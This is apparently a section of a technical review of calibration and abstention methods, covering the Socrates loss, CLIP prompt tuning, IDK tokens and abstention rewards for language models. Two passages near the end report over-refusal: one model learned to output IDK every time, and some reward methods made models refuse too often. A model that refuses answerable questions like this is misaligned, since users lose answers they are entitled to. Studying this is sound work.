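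With the pre-trained network, Socrates loss and the contrastive method CCL-SC were both accurate but underconfident, and Socrates loss had eight times the ECE. The unknown class can't have had much effect here either, because with α = 0.999 and only 50 epochs, its weight 1 − t stays below 0.05 for every image. The loss was therefore close to focal loss with γ = 1 and an unused extra output. The focal term lowers confidence, and a fine-tuned network may have little overconfidence to remove.

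The other six methods in the table that need no rescaling look inaccurate because their averages mix successful and failed runs. Cross-entropy's mean accuracy of 70.98% and standard deviation of 19.18 points would fit two runs at about 92% and three at about 57%. The figures for Self-Adaptive Training fit the same pattern.

Cross-entropy itself probably didn't cause these runs to fail. CCL-SC also uses it alone for the first 25 epochs, though with batches of 64 images instead of 128, and all five of its runs succeeded. The unknown class is also unlikely to have prevented failures with Socrates loss, given its tiny weight. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues used the same learning rates for every loss and left the failures for later investigation.

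The accuracy comparison is therefore unfair to the baselines, but the calibration figures are still informative. The five cross-entropy runs had a mean ECE of 1.49 points and a standard deviation of 0.37, so none of them can have had an ECE above about 2.2. Any run that reached 92% was as accurate as the Socrates networks and much better calibrated. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each loss until all runs converged. It would also include focal loss with γ = 1, since the focal baseline used γ = 2.

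### Does calibration survive fine-tuning?

Many popular pre-trained models were optimised for accuracy, and the people who adapt them often lack the data to correct their confidence. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues argue that calibrated weights could carry over to new tasks, which would matter most to people without that data.

Their experiment doesn't test whether pre-training with Socrates loss affects calibration after fine-tuning, because they used the loss only to fine-tune a network that others had pre-trained in the ordinary way. To test this, one could pre-train two copies of a network, one with Socrates loss and one with cross-entropy, then fine-tune both identically and compare their ECE on the new task.

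The work they cite for starting from a calibrated model, *Co-Tuning for Transfer Learning* (You, Kou and colleagues, 2020), used a post-hoc calibration method. Co-Tuning keeps the old last layer during fine-tuning instead of discarding it. It first estimates how the new classes relate to the old ones. For example, an "elephant" in the new dataset corresponds partly to "Indian elephant" and partly to "African elephant" in ImageNet. The network then learns from both the new label and this mixture of old labels.

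The quality of the mixture depends on the old network's probabilities, so You and colleagues correct them with temperature scaling. They recommend that providers publish the temperature with the model, since it is a single number. With 15% of the training images of a car dataset, their method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 46.0%. So a post-hoc correction can be useful in transfer learning, at least when the old last layer is kept.

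Other studies give reasons to doubt that good calibration would last through fine-tuning. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. Before fine-tuning, the newest models were underconfident on ImageNet, and corrupting the images lowered their ECE because it reduced their accuracy more than their confidence. After fine-tuning on skin photographs, corruption raised the ECE of every model, as it does for older networks. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from pre-training on vast numbers of similar images, not from the architecture.

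Their results also strongly support temperature scaling with pre-trained models. It cut the ECE of the underconfident ConvNeXt on ImageNet from 9.4 to 1.6 points, and it and a close variant were the most reliable corrections on the medical images. But it can worsen calibration when conditions change. On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, it raised the ECE of EVA, another new model, by 3.4 points.

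### Models that match images with text

Many pre-trained vision models now learn from captions instead of class labels. The best known is CLIP, which turns images and texts into feature vectors and assigns each image the class whose name has the closest vector. It can classify "zero-shot", meaning without training on the classes it has to recognize. People often adapt it by prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a few vectors to put around the class names.

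Zero-shot CLIP is reasonably well calibrated, but adapting it often makes its calibration worse. *M-PFT* (2026) compared several prompt-tuning methods on ten datasets. On classes left out of the tuning, zero-shot CLIP had an average ECE of 4.43 points, while two popular methods, CoOp and ProDA, had 12.63 and 9.03. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studied training CLIP across many devices and found that calibration depended heavily on which parts of the model were tuned. Tuning the main network gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration than tuning the prompts.

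Most proposed remedies try to preserve properties of the original CLIP, and the two described here don't need an unknown class. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. One keeps the margins between the logits of different classes large and even, and the other keeps the mean and spread of the text features close to the original model's. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) rescales each prediction after training, according to how far its logits have moved from the original CLIP's.

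For pre-trained models, the closest method to outlier training uses words instead of images. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes nouns from the dictionary database WordNet that are related to the known classes but don't overlap with them. For a set of aircraft models such as the A380, these include "military plane" and "air transport". Tuning keeps the text features of these nouns close to those of the original CLIP. Changing the nouns during training worked better than using a fixed list, which the model could overfit. The nouns only stabilize training, and the model has no "unknown" class.

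*Unified uncertainty calibration* (2023) adds abstention as an extra outcome alongside a classifier's K known classes. It combines the classifier's uncertainty between those classes with a separate measure of how unfamiliar the input is, and calibrates the probabilities of all K + 1 outcomes jointly. It is a framework for combining uncertainties, not a training loss like Socrates, so its good results on ImageNet benchmarks don't show whether training a large model with an unknown class would help.

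### An "I don't know" token for language models

A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) adds an IDK token to a pre-trained model's vocabulary and continues pre-training with a new loss. The method needs no question-and-answer data or uncertainty labels, because the next token in the training text shows whether the model's prediction was right.

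Let p_y be the probability of the correct token, p_u that of IDK, and p_max the highest probability of any token. When the model's top choice is wrong, the loss is

L = −[ (1 − λ) log p_y + λ log p_u ], with λ = Π × (1 − p_y / p_max)

The setting Π is 0.5. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" 0.6 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.6) = 0.33, so the target is 0.67 for "France" and 0.33 for IDK. When the top choice is right, the loss is

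L = −log p_y − log(1 − p_u)

Both formulas closely resemble the image losses. The first is the loss from Self-Adaptive Training, but its target depends only on the current prediction, so the algorithm stores nothing between steps. The second adds the abstention penalty from the Deep Abstaining Classifier, but only when the model's prediction is correct.

IDK can become the most probable token even though it never gets more than half of any single target. Suppose the model can't tell which of nine sentence endings is correct, and one is correct 20% of the time and the other eight 10% each. IDK gets part of the target every time the model guesses wrong, while the rest is split between the nine endings. If we treat λ as fixed during each step, training settles at a probability of about 0.41 for IDK and 0.13 for the most likely ending. An ordinary model would guess that ending and be wrong 80%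 of the time.

Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, this way on a billion tokens and had it complete factual sentences. They compared it with three ways of using the original model. The first withholds an answer if the probability of its first token is too low. The second, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and withholds the answer unless the reply is "true". The third, semantic entropy, samples several answers and gives one only if more than half agree in meaning. The table gives precision (the share of the answers given that are correct), then recall (the share of all questions answered correctly), in per cent.

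| Questions | Original model | Probability threshold | P(True) | Semantic entropy | IDK token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 / 48.1 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 54.4 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 38.9 | 71.1 / 40.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 / 71.2 | 80.4 / 63.5 | 73.8 / 65.1 | 88.0 / 65.4 | 88.5 / 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 / 45.8 | 64.4 / 33.5 | 54.9 / 41.0 | 70.2 / 44.5 | 72.0 / 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 / 52.0 | 70.4 / 41.1 | 58.8 / 47.5 | 68.5 / 52.5 | 72.5 / 52.0 |
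| PopQA | 35.5 / 35.5 | 64.6 / 20.6 | 40.3 / 29.0 | 68.7 / 20.4 | 78.1 / 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 48% to about 20%, and recall stayed the same. On PopQA, the model became more precise but gave far fewer correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model got 355 right and 645 wrong, while the new one got 205 right and 57 wrong and declined the rest. The benefit was smaller on multiple-choice tests, where precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8% and recall fell to 20.8%.

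Training on the same text with ordinary cross-entropy left the results almost unchanged, which suggests that the loss was responsible. But the probability threshold was applied only to the original model. The IDK-trained model's ordinary confidence might have worked as well as its new output, as with the image classifiers in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

Training can also collapse. Without the limit Π and the penalty on right answers, the model learned to output IDK every time. Even with both, training broke down for the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. This made the loss and gradients huge. At the worst point, the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right. Larger models did not have this problem, and recall improved steadily with size. Scores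 on three summarisation tasks fell by at most 0.3 points.

Cohen and colleagues call this a calibration method, but precision and recall measure selective answering, not calibration.

### From a token to a reward

Later methods added the extra token during fine-tuning instead of pre-training, which takes much less compute. SEAL, a 2025 method that *PRISM* (2026) uses as a baseline, adds a rejection token and a loss term that discourages needless abstention. As the model writes an answer, SEAL also uses the token's probability at each step to penalise risky continuations.

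*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) objects that deciding token by token forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal. Its method asks the model each training question five times and counts the correct answers. Questions the model never gets right receive a sixth of the full training weight, and the method adds IDK after the answer instead of replacing it. The user sees both unless they suppress the warning.

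On science questions, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 62.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The answers it labeled IDK were wrong 78% of the time, about twice the rate for all its answers, and it labeled only 4% of its correct answers IDK. The label was less informative on medical questions. Answers labeled IDK were wrong 91% of the time, but more than 81% of all answers were wrong, and 22% of the correct answers were also labeled IDK.

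Other recent methods replace the special loss with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, which scores correct answers, abstentions and errors differently. This scoring resembles Chow's rule, which sets a fixed penalty for abstaining. The method needs no extra output, since a language model can already write "I don't know". According to *KARL* (2026), earlier methods of this kind reduced false statements but also made models refuse too often and lowered their overall accuracy.
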